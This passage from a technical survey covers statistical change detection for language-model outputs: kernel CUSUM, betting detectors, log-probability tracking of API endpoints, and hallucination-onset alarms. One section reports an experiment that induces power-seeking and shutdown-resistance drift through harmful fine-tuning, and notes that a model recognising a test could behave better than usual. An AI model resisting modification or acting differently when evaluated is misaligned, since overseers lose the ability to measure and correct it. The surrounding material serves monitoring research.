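In an example with r = 1, two earlier outputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0), and two recent ones are (0, 1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8, 0). The earlier outputs have a similarity of 0.67, and so do the recent ones. The four pairs of one earlier and one recent output have similarities of 0.14, 0.04, 0.45 and 0.14, which average 0.19. The estimate of MMD² is 0.67 + 0.67 − 2 × 0.19 = 0.96. If the reference model's answer is (0, 0, 1), all four outputs are 1.41 away from it, so a score based on that distance would show no change.

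This estimate leaves out each output's similarity to itself, so unlike the histogram divergences, it averages zero when nothing has changed. However, comparing two samples of 1,000 outputs requires computing about two million similarities, and that number grows with the square of the sample size. Kalinke, Heyden and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy on Exponential Windows for Online Change Detection* that this quadratic growth rules out the standard estimators for live streams.

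### Many windows at once

In *Online Kernel CUSUM for Change-Point Detection*, Wei and Xie (2022) keep the computation per observation constant by limiting how far back the detector looks. The operator supplies a reference sample from before any change, and the detector draws N blocks of w outputs from it at random. The detector also stores the w most recent outputs from the stream.

For every window length B from 2 to w, the detector compares the last B outputs with B outputs from each reference block and averages the N estimates of MMD². To make windows of different lengths comparable, it divides this average by the standard deviation the average would have if there were no change, which it estimates from the reference sample. This standard deviation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/B, so a given MMD produces a larger standardized value in a longer window. The detector raises an alarm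 when the largest standardized value reaches a threshold b.

The older Scan B method uses only one window length. Soon after a change, its window still contains many outputs from before the change, which weaken the evidence. The kernel CUSUM can select the window that starts at the change, much as CUSUM selects the best starting point.

For each new output, the detector computes similarities only between that output and the stored recent and reference outputs. It then calculates the statistic for the shortest window and lengthens the window one output at a time, adding only the pairs that involve the extra output. Each step takes on the order of Nw² operations, so the worst case is constant for fixed N and w. With 15 blocks and a maximum window of 50, each output needs about 800 new similarities. For embeddings of 384 numbers, that takes roughly a million operations, far fewer than a large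 reference model needs for one token.

### The threshold and the window

Wei and Xie derive an approximation for the average run length:

ARL ≈ √(2π) × b × exp(b²/2) / w.

For an ARL of 10,000 and a maximum window of 200, the formula gives a threshold of 4.9. It treats the standardized statistic as normally distributed, but without a change the statistic behaves like a weighted sum of squares, which produces large values much more often. Wei and Xie acknowledge in an appendix that this threshold is too low to meet the ARL target as the target grows, and they offer a correction for skewness. In their simulations, the corrected thresholds were reasonably accurate for normal data but less so for exponential and Laplace data, especially at high ARLs.

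The error can be severe for a single score. Suppose the kernel CUSUM monitors the scores in the running example, with a large reference sample and r set to the median distance between scores. An ARL of 10,000 then needs a threshold of roughly 10. With a threshold of 4.9, a false alarm would come every few hundred observations.

The expected detection delay is approximately b/(ρ × MMD²), where ρ is a constant that depends on the kernel, the baseline and N. This gives about 100 observations in the running example, compared with 49 for CUSUM and 63 for FOCuS. The maximum window must be longer than the delay. With a window of 50, the statistic would average about 4.8 after the change, so the detector would usually miss the change.

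Wei and Xie define the best maximum window as the shortest one whose delay is within a small tolerance of the delay with unlimited memory. They prove that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of the ARL. This makes sense because the delay itself grows with the logarithm of the ARL, and outputs from before the change add no evidence. In their simulations, lengthening the window from 40 to 50 helped less than lengthening it from 30 to 40.

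The results for the ARL, the delay and the best window are asymptotic, meaning they become accurate as b grows. None guarantees a minimum ARL at a particular threshold. The ARL result also assumes independent outputs.

### Simulation results

Wei and Xie therefore set the thresholds in their comparisons by simulation, for an ARL of 1,000. Each stream contained standard normal vectors until observation 100 and vectors from another distribution afterwards. The delays below are averages over the runs in which the detector found the change:

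| Distribution after the change | Kernel CUSUM | Scan B | Window-limited GLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of normals, 20 dimensions | 29 | 35 | 31 |
| Mixture of normals, 50 dimensions | 47 | 50 | 393 |
| Laplace, 20 dimensions | 15 | 27 | 34 |
| Exponential, 20 dimensions | 21 | 33 | 44 |
| Uniform, 20 dimensions | 5 | 15 | 10 |

An ordinary CUSUM given both distributions needed 13 observations to detect the change for the first mixture and only 2 for the second. Not knowing the distributions therefore adds much more delay in 50 dimensions than in 20. The thresholds for the first mixture seem to have been too low. The kernel CUSUM raised an alarm before the change in 21% of runs and the ordinary CUSUM in 16%, although an ARL of 1,000 with geometric run lengths implies about 10%.

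In four other simulations, each vector depended on earlier ones after the change. Wei and Xie report that their method had the shortest delay, but in three of the four the results look almost like chance. In one of those three, it raised an alarm in 59% of the runs that had no earlier false alarm, after 351 observations on average. A detector unaffected by the change would also raise an alarm in about 59% of runs, after about 383 observations. MMD compares two sets of outputs without regard to their order, so it can miss a change in how each output depends on the previous one.

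The results on real data were mixed too. When accelerometer readings switched from walking to jogging, the kernel CUSUM took 38 observations to detect the change and Scan B took 74. When the person stopped walking and stayed still, the kernel CUSUM missed the change in 8 of 10 trials and Scan B missed none.

Wei and Xie found longer detection delays when the bandwidth r was well below or well above the median distance between reference outputs. This fits Singh's explanation of why MMD missed the drift in daily batches.

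### Kernel detectors without a fixed window

*Optimal Online Change Detection via Random Fourier Features* (Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun, 2025) describes a detector that needs neither a reference sample nor a maximum window. It replaces each output with a list of sines and cosines at randomly chosen frequencies. The dot product of two such lists approximates the kernel, so the MMD is approximately the distance between two average lists. The detector stores sums over blocks whose lengths are powers of two, as ADWIN does, and compares the stream before and after each block boundary. Its memory and its time per output grow with the logarithm of the stream's length. If the outputs are independent, the operator can choose a threshold that guarantees either a minimum ARL or a maximum PFA.

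*Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (Jiang and Bodenham, 2026) uses the same sines and cosines but keeps a single weighted average that gradually forgets old outputs. Time and memory per output are constant, and the detector forgets faster when new outputs look unusual. The paper's PFA bound assumes forgetting rates fixed in advance, so it does not cover this adaptive version, whose thresholds are set by simulation. In the paper's comparison, no method detected every type of change fastest, and the kernel CUSUM and Scan B took substantially more computing time than the others.

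The statistic is the squared length of the average list. With a Gaussian kernel, this length is the same before and after a pure shift in the mean, so the method can detect such a shift only while the average includes both old and new outputs.

### Simulated thresholds that change over time

Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2022), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, measured how far the actual ARL differs from the target with asymptotic thresholds. They tested Scan B with the skewness correction, a window of 25 and a reference sample of 1,000, at target ARLs from 128 to 1,024. With normal data, the actual ARL was 20% to 25% above the target. With uniform data, it ranged from about 30% above the target to about 30% below it.

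When windows overlap, a fixed threshold also makes false alarms more likely at the first test than at later ones. If the first full window raises no alarm, the next one probably won't either, because it contains nearly the same outputs. Cobb and colleagues correct for this with a separate threshold for each of the first W tests, where W is the window length.

The method finds these thresholds by repeatedly setting aside 2W − 1 outputs from the reference sample as a short artificial stream and comparing its windows with the remaining reference outputs. For a target ARL of 1,000, the first threshold is the value that 0.1% of the artificial streams exceed at the first test. The method discards those streams, chooses the second threshold so that 0.1% of the remaining streams exceed it, and continues this way for W tests, after which the threshold stays constant. As a result, the chance of a false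 alarm at each test is about 0.1% if no alarm has come yet, which makes the run length geometric.

With these thresholds, the ARL was within about 1% of the target, and the detector was as sensitive as Scan B at the same ARL. In a test on hospital tissue scans, the target ARL was 5,000 observations and the measured ARL was 4,949. When scans began to come from a new hospital, the detector took an average of 53 observations to detect the change. These run lengths are averages over many reference samples or configurations, so a single installation could be further from its target. The method also assumes that outputs are independent.

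The time per output is proportional to the size of the reference sample. With 1,000 reference outputs, the detector computes about 1,000 similarities for each new output, because it computes the total similarity within the reference sample only once. Setting the thresholds takes longer. For an ARL of 10,000, only about ten of 100,000 artificial streams exceed the first threshold, so an accurate estimate requires many more streams. An operator could calibrate the kernel CUSUM in the same way, since its statistic also depends on a fixed number of recent outputs.

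### Learning what to bet on

A kernel that responds to every kind of change is not especially sensitive to any one of them. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) use a detector that learns from the stream which change to look for. It estimates when a change might have occurred, then trains a classifier to tell outputs before that point from later ones. The classifier becomes a witness function f, which scores each output between 0 and 1, with higher scores for outputs that resemble the later group.

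The detector then bets that the next output will score above the baseline average. It estimates that average from m calibration outputs collected before monitoring. The sum-form e-detector becomes

Mₜ = (Mₜ₋₁ + 1) × (1 + λ × [f(Xₜ) − average of f over the calibration outputs]),

with λ = 0.5 in the experiments. If the new output scores 0.9 and the calibration average is 0.5, the gambler's wealth grows by 20%. The detector can retrain the classifier after every output, because it chooses each bet before the next output arrives. It must not use the calibration outputs for training.

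If the true baseline average were known, an alarm at M = b would guarantee an ARL of at least b. With a finite calibration sample, the guarantee holds only in the limit as m grows, which Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues prove for independent outputs and a suitably restricted class of classifiers. They call such a process an asymptotic e-detector.

Simulations without a change suggest that a small m can be enough. With 30 calibration outputs, the ARL met targets of up to 10,000, but with 10 it fell short of 10,000. When the witness function was fixed, the ARL was far above the target. But these are averages, and individual calibration samples can give very different results. For scores with a standard deviation of 0.22, the average of 30 outputs has a typical error of 0.04. If the witness function never changes, an average that is 0.04 too low can let the wealth reach 10,000 within several hundred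 normal outputs, while one that is 0.04 too high almost never leads to a false alarm. The very long runs in the second case raise the ARL. Retraining reduces the problem because the error changes with each new classifier.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues tested several versions of the detector. One trains its classifier on embeddings. Another asks a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the outputs and answer them, and a third averages the first two. The researchers compared them with conformal detectors that used fixed scores, such as the distance from the average calibration embedding:

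- In restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The question-based detector was the fastest and usually found the right question. It was only slightly slower than a detector given the true direction of the change.
- In bird photographs, either yellow bills or white crowns became more common. The combined detector was the fastest, followed by the question-based one.
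- In notes that an AI system drafted for rheumatologists, the change was a real update to the system. The embedding-based and combined detectors were the fastest. The questions showed that clinicians less often had to remove unnecessary material after the update, which agreed with the clinicians' own reports.

The comparison did not include the kernel CUSUM, so it doesn't show which is faster. The streams were also short, at 250 to 350 outputs. With 1,000 outputs a day, a typical threshold of 300 would allow about three false alarms daily.

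Updating the wealth takes constant time, but learning the bets takes longer as the stream grows, because the detector searches the whole history for a change-point. The question-based version must also apply each new question to earlier outputs. Its median cost ranged from $1.64 per stream for one set of bird photographs to $13.59 for the clinical notes, or about five cents per note. An operator could limit the search to a fixed number of recent outputs without affecting the false-alarm guarantee. The model that answers the questions must stay the same, because an unannounced update could look like a change in the stream.

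### Text or a single score

Monitoring whole outputs covers more kinds of change but usually takes longer to detect a specific one. Suppose embeddings have 384 independent coordinates with equal spread, and a change shifts them by half a standard deviation in one direction. At an ARL of 10,000, a CUSUM on that direction takes 49 observations to detect the change. The kernel CUSUM takes about 600, because its statistic includes noise from all 384 coordinates. With a window of 1,000 and 15 reference blocks, it would also need about 15 million operations per output, in addition to computing the similarities. Real embeddings often have correlated coordinates, which reduces the number of independent directions and the delay.

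A divergence score also uses the reference model's answer to the same prompt. If users start asking about a different topic, the embeddings of the outputs change even though the model has not. The divergence between the two models may change much less, because both receive the new prompts, but it can still increase if they disagree more on the new topic.

An alarm on a divergence score shows whether the model has moved closer to the reference or further from it, but an alarm on MMD shows only that the outputs differ, so somebody has to read them to find out how. The learned questions can help with this, but Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues warn that the questions may describe something that merely changed at the same time as the real cause.

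Monitoring a single score also gives stronger false-alarm guarantees, because an e-detector needs no calibration sample if a bound on the score's mean under normal conditions is known.

An operator can run both monitors by dividing the permitted false alarms between them. Giving the single-score CUSUM an ARL of 12,500 and the kernel CUSUM an ARL of 50,000 keeps the combined ARL at about 10,000. In the running example, this adds only about two observations to the single-score CUSUM's delay.

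## Log-probability tracking of language model APIs

A provider can replace the language model behind an API (application programming interface) without changing the model's name. Customers cannot see the model's weights, so they can check for a change only by sending requests and paying for the answers. Running a detector on those answers costs almost nothing by comparison, so the price of the requests limits how often anyone can test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the DailyBench project ran benchmark questions on five models four times a day, at $5 a day, and stopped after 40 days because of the expense.

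Their own method, log-probability tracking (LT), buys one token at a time. It sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Providers that offer this return between 5 and 20 of them. LT collects N responses from each of two periods, averages each token's log-probability within each period, and computes

S = average over tokens of |mean in period 1 − mean in period 2|.

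If one token's mean log-probability moves from −0.40 to −0.45 and another's from −1.90 to −1.75, S is (0.05 + 0.15)/2 = 0.10 nats. A token missing from a response gets the lowest log-probability in that response, since its true value cannot be higher.

A permutation test then checks whether S is unusually large. It repeatedly splits the pooled responses at random into two groups of N and recomputes S. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the observed S. LT keeps a fixed number of responses, so its time and memory per test are constant even in the worst case.

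The method works only where the provider returns log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, Chauvin and colleagues found that 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach did so, or 23%. (An endpoint is one model offered by one provider.)

### Why the values vary

Log-probabilities for the same prompt can vary between requests, even though the model computes them before the random sampling that makes a chatbot's answers differ. Computers round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to this effect. Successive requests may also go to different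 types of hardware.

LT treats each log-probability as a draw from a distribution and tests whether that distribution has changed, because checking whether two responses have identical log-probabilities would raise constant false alarms.

### The TinyChange benchmark

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change LT can detect. It contains 58 altered versions of each model, made by fine-tuning the model, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. They applied it to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They mixed the test prompts with ordinary requests to imitate a busy server, but did not imitate routing between different types of hardware, so real endpoints may be noisier.

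They compared LT with two methods that use only the text of the answers. One compares scores on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The other, Model Equality Testing (MET), applies maximum mean discrepancy to 50-token answers to 25 prompts. Each test used ten responses per prompt from each version. The AUC in the table is the probability that a changed model gives a larger test statistic than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

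| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| LT | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MET | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are at GPT-4.1 prices for one response per prompt each hour, so collecting ten responses takes ten hours. LT was more accurate overall than the algebra questions, but the difference is within the margin of error. LT's main advantages are its price and its sensitivity to small changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when only one weight in 1,024 had been deleted, the smallest deletion tested. The algebra questions reached that AUC only when one weight in 16 had been deleted, and MET only when half had been.

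The smallest fine-tuning change that LT detected was a single training step on one conversation. Every method had difficulty detecting low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources, because it changes the weights much less. In one model, 256 LoRA steps moved the weights about as far as one ordinary fine-tuning step.

An AUC of 0.9 may still be too low for hourly monitoring. If the statistic were normal with the same spread before and after a change, a single test would detect the change 57% of the time at the 5% level, but only 3% of the time at a level of 1 in 10,000.

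### What tracking real endpoints found

Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of the suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change.

For these alarms, the study compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them each hour, instead of using the permutation test. It raised an alarm if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means token probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the study would have missed changes as subtle as the smallest in TinyChange.

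Most of the 37 changes are unconfirmed. Two providers did not reply to questions about them, and two others, Lambda and Nebius, declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. One alarm was probably superficial, because the names of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not.

Providers can also make LT harder to use. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter. A provider could recognise the "x" prompt and return stored values.

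### B3IT and border inputs

Most endpoints return only text. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, ICML 2026) introduces Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the model's first choice.

Ties help because of how models use temperature, the setting that controls randomness. A model gives each token a score called a logit. If the top two logits differ by d and no other token matters, the model picks the leader with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d/τ)) at temperature τ. Suppose a small change in the weights raises d by 0.01:

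| Temperature | Leader's probability, tied before | Leader's probability, 0.5 ahead before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 62.2% → 62.5% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | 99.3% → 99.4% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

The information one answer gives about the change is proportional to p(1 − p)/τ², where p is the leader's probability and τ is the temperature. For a tie this is 1/(4τ²), which grows without limit as τ approaches zero. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than τ², so the information approaches zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove the same result for full language models and almost every direction in which the weights can change.

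Rounding and variation between batches make near-ties between two logits common enough to find in practice, although exact ties almost never occur in theory. B3IT sends thousands of very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer, called border inputs. It found at least one on 78% of 131 endpoints. It records 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs. Each later test collects three new answers per input and measures how far their distribution has moved from the reference. These fixed sample sizes keep the time and memory per test constant.

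On an extended TinyChange with nine models, B3IT had an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly tests. The best earlier text-only method, MET at temperature 0, had an AUC of 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. For a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was 0.87. Its requests cost about as much as LT's, but it sends 15 an hour instead of one.

The researchers also monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and identified eight changes. The provider Together AI had announced one of them, the replacement of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with a different, larger model. B3IT cannot monitor endpoints that hide a model's reasoning, because it requires access to the first token. After a change, it must also search for new border inputs.

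### False alarms in continuous use

Neither LT nor B3IT limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. If LT's p-values are valid, Nguyen and Wang's inequality guarantees only that an hourly test at the 5% level will run for an average of at least 10.5 hours before a false alarm. Guaranteeing an average of a year requires a level of about 1 in 17,500 and more than 17,500 random splits, because with 1,000 splits the p-value is zero about once in 1,000 tests even if nothing has changed.

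The 12-standard-deviation rule has no stated false-alarm rate. If the distribution of S is unknown, a value that far above the mean can occur with probability up to 1/145, which guarantees an ARL of only about three days. The actual ARL is much longer. The study made about 375,000 hourly checks, so even if all 37 alarms were false, the rate would be one per 10,000 checks.

For B3IT, Chauvin and colleagues bound the errors of a simple test that raises an alarm if a token appears in one set of answers but not in the other. If two tokens are equally likely and the test draws three new answers to a prompt, all three are the same 25% of the time, and the missing token causes a false alarm. With five such prompts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 76%. Drawing ten new answers per prompt would reduce it to about 1%.

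The monitoring study instead used the distance between the old and new answer distributions, averaged over the prompts. It reported a change only if this distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four. If the answers are independent, this rule makes false alarms extremely unlikely, but detection takes at least four days. The rule may also miss some changes, such as a two-way tie collapsing to one of its tokens, because the distance is then about 0.5.

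*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that accumulates evidence over time. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests, compares embeddings of the answers with a baseline set, and converts the resulting p-values into e-values. In tests it detected a new model or a less precise version of the same model at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a change in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Its guarantee is unclear because all the p-values depend on the same baseline set and the paper does not describe how the system combines them.

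### Feeding the scores to a CUSUM or an e-detector

The detectors from earlier sections could turn these scores into alarms with a known ARL. The two constructions below illustrate how. Neither paper tests them, though the LT paper suggests CUSUM as future work.

Suppose the log-probability of one token has a standard deviation of 0.10 nats, and a change moves its mean by 0.05 nats in either direction. The shift is half a standard deviation, as in the running example, so a pair of CUSUMs again has an ARL of 10,000 and a delay of 55 observations. With hourly requests, the pair raises one false alarm every 14 months and detects the change in a little over two days, for less than a tenth of a cent.

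Comparing adjacent 24-hour windows of the same values, at the same ARL, would detect this change only about one time in ten. By 48 hours after the change, both windows contain only post-change values, so a change missed by then stays undetected.

The CUSUM figures assume independent values and a known baseline mean. If log-probabilities followed server load, they would be correlated, and the operator would have to set the threshold using data with the same daily pattern. An operator who doesn't know the mean could use the version of FOCuS that estimates it from the stream.

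A border input suits an e-detector because each answer can count as 1 for the first token and 0 for the second. With 50 reference answers, the estimated share of each token has a typical error of 7 percentage points, so the operator might assume that neither token's probability exceeds 65% before a change, whatever the earlier answers were. The detector bets half of each new dollar on each token, using the bet from the e-detector section with λ = 0.9 and m = 0.65. If a change makes the model always choose the same token, the bet on that token grows by 48% per answer. The total wealth then reaches the alarm threshold of 10,000 after 23 answers, and this threshold keeps the ARL at 10,000 answers or more.

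This guarantee would fail if the API always returned the same token when the server had little traffic, because that token's share would then exceed 65% for hours at a time. The detector would also miss a change that moved the shares only from 50–50 to 60–40.

### Detecting a change and detecting a harmful one

These methods respond to almost any change in how a provider runs a model, including changes that make no difference to users. In December 2025, Stability Monitor raised an alarm for an endpoint at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved the model to other hardware after a machine failed. At another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every check of one model in November 2025 triggered an alarm.

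A change in settings can trigger a test meant to detect a change of model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested resellers by asking a model to choose from short lists, such as numbers or colours, and comparing its choices with those of a trusted endpoint. The test usually detected a substituted model with 250 requests, for less than five cents. But for some models, minor changes in configuration caused the test to reject an endpoint that was serving the right model.

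However, a change of hardware can be harmful. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that changing the batch size or type of processor can significantly alter a model's responses. In models that reason before answering, a rounding difference in an early token can change the chain of reasoning and reduce accuracy. Chauvin argues in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that small changes are acceptable if providers disclose them, so that customers can check their own uses.

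The size of a change in log-probabilities is also a poor guide to its importance. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) measures both the average and the most extreme departures from a reference. The two measures can rank endpoints differently, and the results suggest that extreme departures may matter more for long tasks.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures harmful changes directly. Its 395 questions test whether a model declines resources beyond what its task needs, accepts being stopped or modified, and refuses harmful requests. The model answers each question twice, and a second language model classifies every answer as aligned or not. Comparing the two sets of answers shows how much apparent drift is noise. For the questions about resources, the 95% interval for the difference between the two sets wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases,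 which matches the expected 5%.

To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open-weight models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. The table gives results for one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers. The middle columns show how far the share of aligned answers about resources fell below that of a version trained only on correct advice. The last column shows how far an internal measure of power-seeking moved towards its value in the version trained only on harmful advice.

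| Harmful share of training answers | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off | Internal measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 points | 5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 1 point | 15 points | 49% |
| 75% | 1 point | 30 points | 71% |
| 90% | 9 points | 36 points | 94% |
| 100% | 12 points | 43 points | 100% |

With reasoning on, the instrument could detect falls of about 3 points, so it found no drift until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, the same weights showed a large change at 50%. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the model had finished, hid most of the drift at the 75% level. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so the model was not producing good answers from misaligned reasoning.

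Kaplan calls the internal measure "sensitive but not specific". Training the model on correct advice alone moved the measure about twice as far as then adding harmful content did, even though training on correct advice did not make the model's answers about resources any less aligned. The same criticism applies to log-probabilities, which would probably also change after either kind of training.

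The instrument was tested on only two small models and no provider updates, and a model that detects that the questions are a test could behave better than usual. Its readings also varied by up to 3 points between servers. It is not designed for continuous use. Comparing all three tendencies every month at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms a year.

An operator could run LT or B3IT continuously and use Kaplan's questions only after an alarm, which would save most of the expense. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using LT to prompt a fuller investigation. But either test can miss a harmful change. If a provider shortens a model's reasoning to save money, the weights stay the same and the first-token log-probabilities may too. In Kaplan's experiment, removing the reasoning exposed a drift of more than 20 points in a model that had seemed unaffected.

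## Alarms inside a generated answer and across a conversation

The streams considered so far run for days or months. Operators also want an alarm inside a single answer, before a user reads an invented fact, or partway through a conversation that has started to go wrong. These streams last a few hundred tokens or a hundred turns, so a detector has little time to learn a baseline and may not have enough evidence before the stream ends.

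### The first hallucinated token

A hallucination is text that a language model has made up or that contradicts its sources. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (June 2026), Itkin treats the first hallucinated token of an answer as the change-point. The answers come from *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 responses that language models wrote from supplied documents. Human annotators marked the hallucinated words. The test set has 2,700 answers of about 125 tokens each, and 943 of them contain a hallucination.

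The detector in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) computes 33 numbers for each token. Twenty describe the text, for example whether the word appears in the source document. Seven come from a model that estimates whether each sentence follows from the source or contradicts it. The other six mostly measure how improbable the token is under a separate language model with 1.1 billion parameters. None requires access to the model that generated the answer, so the method also works on answers from closed models.

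CUSUM needs the log-likelihood ratio of these 33 numbers, but nobody knows their distributions. Itkin therefore trains a classifier to estimate the probability p̂ that a token is hallucinated. By Bayes' rule, the odds p̂/(1 − p̂) equal the likelihood ratio times the odds before seeing the features, so their logarithm is the log-likelihood ratio plus a constant. If training gives the two classes equal weight, the constant is zero. A token with p̂ = 80% then counts 1.39 nats towards a hallucination, and one with p̂ = 30% counts 0.85 nats against. The learned CUSUM adds up these log-odds:

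S ← max(0, S + log[p̂/(1 − p̂)] − k),

where k lies halfway between the average log-odds of faithful and hallucinated tokens.

The best classifier was a small recurrent network, which updates a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens, so its memory and its time per token are constant. It needs fewer than 100,000 operations per token, while the 1.1-billion-parameter model that supplies some of the features needs about two billion.

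Itkin set every detector's threshold for an ARL of 100 tokens, measured on the answers without hallucinations joined end to end:

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, each token separately | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees, each token separately | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, threshold on its output | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
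| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |
| Theoretical floor | 1.3 tokens | |

Every detector in the table except the decision trees caught fewer than a third of onsets. If each miss counts as a delay lasting to the end of the answer, the average delay is 56 to 66 tokens. An alarm before the onset also counts as a miss.

A rule that raises an alarm at random on 1% of tokens has the same ARL and is a rough baseline. In an answer with 45 tokens before the onset and 80 after it, this rule would catch 35% of onsets, with an average delay of 34 tokens, or about 64 tokens counting misses. The linear classifier did little better. The recurrent detectors were much faster when they caught an onset, but did not catch more onsets. Real answers vary in length and real false alarms come in clusters, so small differences from the random rule mean little.

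Even the faster alarms often come too late to stop the first false statement. A hallucinated token has a 90.7% chance of being followed by another, so hallucinated passages average about 11 tokens. Itkin's companion paper reports a median of five. Many alarms must therefore come after the first hallucinated passage has ended, when the features may already look normal again. Page's CUSUM assumes that a change persists, but hallucinated passages often end too soon for that assumption to hold.

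### A better score or more accumulation

Most of the recurrent detector's advantage over the linear classifier comes from a better score for each token. Replacing the linear classifier with boosted trees, which can learn combinations of features, cut the delay by 12.9 tokens. Adding up the trees' scores with CUSUM cut it by another 4.5. Replacing the trees with the recurrent network saved a further 1.9, which is within the margin of error. Accumulation accounts for about a quarter of the total reduction. When Itkin retrained the models with five random seeds, it saved 3.4 tokens on average.

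These comparisons cover only the onsets that each detector caught. A detector can appear faster because it misses the difficult cases, and the recurrent CUSUM caught far fewer onsets than the boosted trees. The breakdown is therefore better evidence of how fast successful alarms are than of how useful each detector is overall.

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, offer a reason why accumulation helps so little. They studied four open-weight models on the same collection, using signals from each model's own token probabilities. These signals detected the first hallucinated token with an AUC near 0.8, but later ones with an AUC only slightly above 0.5, which is barely better than chance. Once a model has written a false name, the words that follow may be predictable. A CUSUM gains little from adding up evidence if nearly all of it arrives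 with one token.

One token is rarely enough, however. If the scores were normal with equal spread, a test with an AUC of 0.8 and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch only about 13% of first tokens.

The floor of 1.3 tokens assumes that each hallucinated token supplies 3.5 nats of evidence. The learned score supplies only 0.78 nats, so the delay formula for a general score gives a delay of 5.9 tokens. Itkin attributes much of the shortfall to the fact that hallucination changes the spread of the features more than their averages, and the shift in the averages supplies only about 0.40 nats. Rescaling the classifier's log-odds cannot shorten the delay, because the threshold changes by the same factor. Adding features from five extra answers to each prompt supplied an estimated 0.83 nats more, but the delay did not improve.

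The floor is optimistic because it treats successive tokens as independent, although several features are running averages, and applies a formula for large ARLs to an ARL of only 100. The measured delays may be optimistic too. According to the companion paper, the entailment features use whole sentences, and another feature is the token's relative position in the answer. A live monitor could not compute the entailment features until the sentence ended, or the relative position until the answer ended.

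### False alarms per token and per answer

An ARL of 100 tokens amounts to a 1% false-alarm rate per token, but users read whole answers. If false alarms fall independently, the share of correct answers that trigger at least one depends heavily on length:

| False alarms per token | ARL | Correct answers flagged, 120 tokens | Correct answers flagged, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 70% | almost 100% |
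| 0.1% | 1,000 | 11% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1.2% | 9.5% |

Clustering would lower these shares, because several false alarms would then fall in the same answer. Itkin reports rates per token to make the results comparable with the theoretical floor. To flag only 1% of correct answers, the detector would need an ARL of about 12,000 tokens. That requires twice as much evidence as an ARL of 100 does, so the predicted delay for the learned score rises from 5.9 to 12 tokens, which is longer than most hallucinated passages.

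To control false alarms per answer, an operator can run the detector on a set of correct answers, restarting it for each answer and recording its highest value. The 99th percentile of those values is the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate per answer. This works even when neighbouring tokens are strongly correlated, provided that future answers resemble the calibration answers. With the 1,757 correct answers in the test set, the 17 or so highest values would determine the threshold.

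Some detectors have no false-alarm target. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) ran a CUSUM on the model's uncertainty as it processed each prompt. They chose the threshold that maximised F1, a measure of classification accuracy.

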